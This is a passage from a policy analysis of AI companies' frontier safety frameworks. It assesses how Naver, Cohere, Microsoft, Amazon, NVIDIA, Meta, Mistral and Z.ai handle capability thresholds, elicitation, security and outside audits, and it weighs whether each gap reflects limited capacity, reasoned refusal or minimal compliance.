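METR leaves the limits blank but supplies reference scores. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, human experts score 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and the older GPT-4o 57.4%. A cautious company might set its limit at 50%. An engineer could run such a test in a day or so.

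If any condition fails, the company must take stricter measures. It must run full evaluations and repeat them every six months, or whenever effective compute has grown fourfold. An outside organisation must approve a written safety argument before the company trains a larger model. If the company can't confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's abilities, it halts development. METR warns that even these measures may not be enough for the most advanced developers.

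The template also closes a loophole in the Seoul commitments, whose scope moves with the frontier. METR's example limits are fixed at the early 2024 frontier. Most language models released in 2026 would exceed those limits, so a late adopter that had used the template would probably be subject to the stricter measures by now.

The template cites a Carnegie paper from December 2024, so companies that published around the Paris summit had at most ten weeks to use the template, and Naver and Magic had published before it came out. If a company's first framework borrows nothing from the template, that is weak evidence of reluctance, though a company that still hasn't borrowed from it two years later has less excuse.

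### Naver

Naver's omissions are fairly consistent with a lack of capacity. Its framework has most of the low-effort provisions, and most of what it lacks is specialised, namely capability thresholds and a commitment to elicitation. In the summer of 2024, few people outside the leading developers knew how to write either.

The missing security measures don't fit this explanation. A large internet company already protects valuable data and employs people who could have described how to secure model weights. Describing ordinary security measures wouldn't have restricted the company, so it had little to gain by omitting them. The drafters may have thought of safety and security as the work of different departments.

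Limited capacity best explains Naver's 2024 text (moderate confidence). It is a weaker explanation for why Naver has not published a newer version, since METR's template and offer of help came after that text. A company without frontier models may not think a revision is worth the trouble.

### Cohere's refusal

Cohere is the only late adopter that argues at length against the usual approach. Its framework describes how other companies set thresholds for catastrophic risks and explains why Cohere doesn't. Cohere says that studies of these risks are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency" and often lack a clear account of how harm would occur.

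Cohere makes two criticisms of research on biological weapons. Researchers look at whether a model gives people access to information, but an attacker must also obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the agent. Researchers also don't systematically compare models with other sources of information, such as the internet. Cohere therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". In its announcement, Cohere (2025) said more bluntly that it was not focused on "speculative risks".

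The criticisms had some merit in early 2025. A study finding that a model answers difficult questions about viruses doesn't show that a novice could grow one. Companies with thresholds have admitted similar problems, and none of the seven CBRN thresholds compared earlier specifies a test result.

But immature evidence doesn't show that a risk is low. A company that waits to observe a catastrophic misuse will act only after the first one has happened. Cohere's two criticisms also concern only biology, and the company gives no separate argument about self-replication or autonomous research.

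The criticism about the internet is also outdated. An uplift trial can use internet access as its baseline, and Anthropic was already running such trials with novices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. Cohere says more work is needed but doesn't say which result would persuade it to add a threshold. It could have promised to run an inexpensive biology benchmark on each model and reconsider if the score approached an expert's.

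Cohere had also signed the Seoul commitments only nine months earlier, promising to set thresholds, and the research can't have been more mature then. The pledge would have allowed thresholds based on context and estimated risk, which Cohere says it cares about.

Cohere has what it calls a "bright line" instead of thresholds. A model may launch if tests show "no significant regressions" compared with earlier versions. This rule works for a model that becomes more biased or easier to manipulate, but not for new dangers, because a model that becomes much better at planning a cyberattack hasn't regressed.

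Small declines could also add up if Cohere compares each model only with the one before. Suppose a drop of two percentage points in the refusal rate doesn't count as significant. Ten such drops would take the rate from 95% to

95 − 10 × 2 = 75%,

and every model along the way would have passed.

Cohere's other main argument is that its customers are businesses, which usually control how their staff use software. It therefore rates malware and child sexual exploitation as unlikely. It rates discriminatory hiring as highly likely and insecure code as medium to high, since both can happen without bad intent.

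The argument doesn't cover a model that anyone can download, because a criminal running it at home has no employer to monitor them. Cohere advertises Command A+ on its website as its most powerful language model and as available open-source. Cohere says the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot, but its framework doesn't describe that profile.

Cohere seems to have left out thresholds because it sincerely doubts the science and has a business reason to focus on ordinary harms (moderate confidence). That makes the omission a reasoned refusal, although Cohere doesn't state what would lead it to add thresholds. Doubt about biology research doesn't explain the missing test interval or the lack of a compliance audit. Minimal compliance explains those omissions somewhat better (low confidence).

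### Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA

These companies could have afforded every provision on the list, so something other than cost must explain what they left out. METR's index lists no second version of any of their frameworks, but it also omits Meta's July 2025 revision, so it may omit others.

Distance from the frontier and business model partly explain why these frameworks are less specific. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models and Amazon sells Anthropic's, so the most capable models they offer customers have usually already been assessed under another developer's framework. NVIDIA makes most of its money from chips. None of the three had as much reason as OpenAI to spend months on thresholds for its own models in early 2025, but that doesn't excuse the gaps in provisions that take little effort.

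**Microsoft** wrote far more than it had to. Its elicitation clause is among the best of the twelve, and it describes four levels of risk for each dangerous ability. But its definition of "low" risk for CBRN weapons is flawed, because it includes any model that "does not respond" to questions about them or gives only public information. A model capable of explaining how to build a weapon could therefore count as low risk if it refused to do so.

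This error doesn't save Microsoft any work, and it fits poorly with the company's promise to look for a model's full capabilities. It looks more like uneven drafting than a strategy, so "minimal compliance" is a poor description of the framework as a whole. The term better describes the lack of an outside audit, which would have been easy to add given Microsoft's internal audits. Confidence in both judgments is moderate.

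**Amazon** has been specific about security for years. In a rapid review of companies' earlier safety policies, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Amazon 58%. It found the policy short and less detailed than others', with a particularly strong section on the physical security of data centres but no commitment to outside audits. The later framework has nearly three pages on security and still doesn't commit to outside audits.

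One explanation is that Amazon describes what it already does for cloud customers, who ask about encryption and certificates. If so, the framework would be shallow in the sense Downs and colleagues use.

Amazon also had some access to expertise. METR lists Amazon among five companies with which it has piloted frontier risk assessments. METR's published report on its early-2026 pilot covers the other four, so Amazon's may have been separate. It may also have come too late to influence the first version of Amazon's framework.

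Minimal compliance is the most likely explanation for Amazon's vague testing clause and missing audit (moderate confidence). Amazon repeated the omission after the earlier review had pointed out the gap, which is stronger evidence than the company's wealth.

Of the items on the low-effort list, **NVIDIA** has only a condition for halting development, the weakest result of the three companies. Unlike Cohere, it doesn't dispute the science. It names cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and large-scale manipulation as possible risks of frontier models but sets no capability threshold for any of them.

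NVIDIA joined the Seoul commitments after the original sixteen companies, so it had longer to consider whether it could meet them. This pattern is consistent with minimal compliance, but also with a small team having written the framework for a part of the business that few executives were watching. Confidence in either explanation is low, mostly because little is known about how NVIDIA wrote the framework.

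### Meta's rewrite

Meta shows how much a wealthy late adopter can improve when it chooses to. It had not yet published a framework when SaferAI rated the companies in October 2024, and Google DeepMind received twice Meta's score, according to Semafor. After publishing one, Meta overtook Google DeepMind in SaferAI's next round of ratings.

Version 2 of Meta's framework, from April 2026, fills several of the gaps described earlier. The 2025 text left release decisions to "a leadership team", whereas the new one names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta now says its risk assessments typically use a model without its safeguards, and that it assigns risk levels with "maximum elicitation" in mind. It also promises the director enough staff, money and computing power to do the work.

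Meta will also publish a preparedness report with each frontier model release, open or closed. A report must describe the time and resources testers spent, compare results with human experts where possible, and disclose changes in training that make a model's reasoning harder to interpret. If Meta removes information, it will explain why as far as it safely can. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the first such report, on Muse Spark, together with the framework.

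California's SB 53 probably explains some of Meta's new provisions, since those on internal use and employee complaints cover subjects the law also addresses. But the details about elicitation and interpretability go beyond the summaries the law requires, so legal pressure isn't the whole explanation.

The new text is less convincing on independence. One passage lets either the Chief AI Officer or the director approve a model, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Both of them, along with the internal governance team, also receive every employee report that the company has broken its framework. An employee who thinks the Chief AI Officer approved a dangerous model would be complaining partly to that same officer. Meta could have sent such complaints to the board, as Anthropic did in its 2025 policy.

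Given the revision, a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain most of Meta's 2025 gaps (high confidence for the unnamed decision-makers, moderate for the testing clauses). Naming the decision-makers meant writing down two job titles, which doesn't take fourteen months of research. It is less certain whether Meta was doing the minimum in 2025 or just hadn't given the document much attention. In 2026 Meta promises much more reporting than the minimum but still no outside audit of its compliance, and that omission is probably a choice (moderate confidence).

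### Signatories without a public framework

A company that publishes no framework may have none, may keep one for internal use, or may have given one to a regulator. These cases differ greatly in how well the company manages risk, but the public can't tell them apart. All three fall short of the Seoul commitments, which call for publication.

Neither Mistral nor Z.ai had a public framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. The work of drafting one is a weak excuse for either company, because METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is in the public domain, comes as an editable document, and is available in English, French and simplified Chinese. A company would still need expertise to use it well, but could adapt the sections on roles and reporting without it.

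**Z.ai** has the better explanation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) notes that publishing one's own safety rules is far less common in Chinese corporate culture, and that companies rely on it less because China already regulates advanced AI. Z.ai has also signed a set of Chinese safety commitments published by a research institute under the industry ministry. The commitments include defining "realistic safety risk baselines" and assessing how people might abuse AI in frontier fields.

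Those commitments partly overlap with a safety framework, but they are general pledges that several companies share, and an outsider can't learn Z.ai's baselines from them. Chinese practice also doesn't explain why Z.ai signed an international pledge to publish and then didn't publish.

Z.ai was the only Chinese company among the five that returned the institute's 35-question survey in 2026, and reviewers found it more transparent than its Chinese peers. A company that can answer those questions can presumably write a short framework, so Z.ai most likely hasn't written one because it defers to the Chinese government (moderate confidence). The reviewers criticized this deference as a strategy for highly advanced systems, calling it "complete passivity".

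**Mistral's** case is harder to excuse, and also more difficult to judge. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice supply their frameworks to the AI Office, so a developer could have one that only officials have read. It is unclear whether Mistral has supplied one.

Mistral didn't return the survey, and it received the lowest overall score of the nine companies in the 2026 index. The reviewers wrote that its leaders consistently play down severe risks and sometimes dismiss them. If the leaders sincerely doubt those risks, Mistral could publish its reasons, as Cohere did. It is fairly likely that Mistral has chosen not to publish (moderate confidence), but the odds that it has a framework at all are close to even.

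Mistral or the AI Office could settle that question without revealing anything sensitive, by confirming that a framework exists and giving its date. There is too little evidence to judge 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute. The institute is based in Abu Dhabi, like G42, which has published a framework, so local rules probably don't explain the institute's silence.
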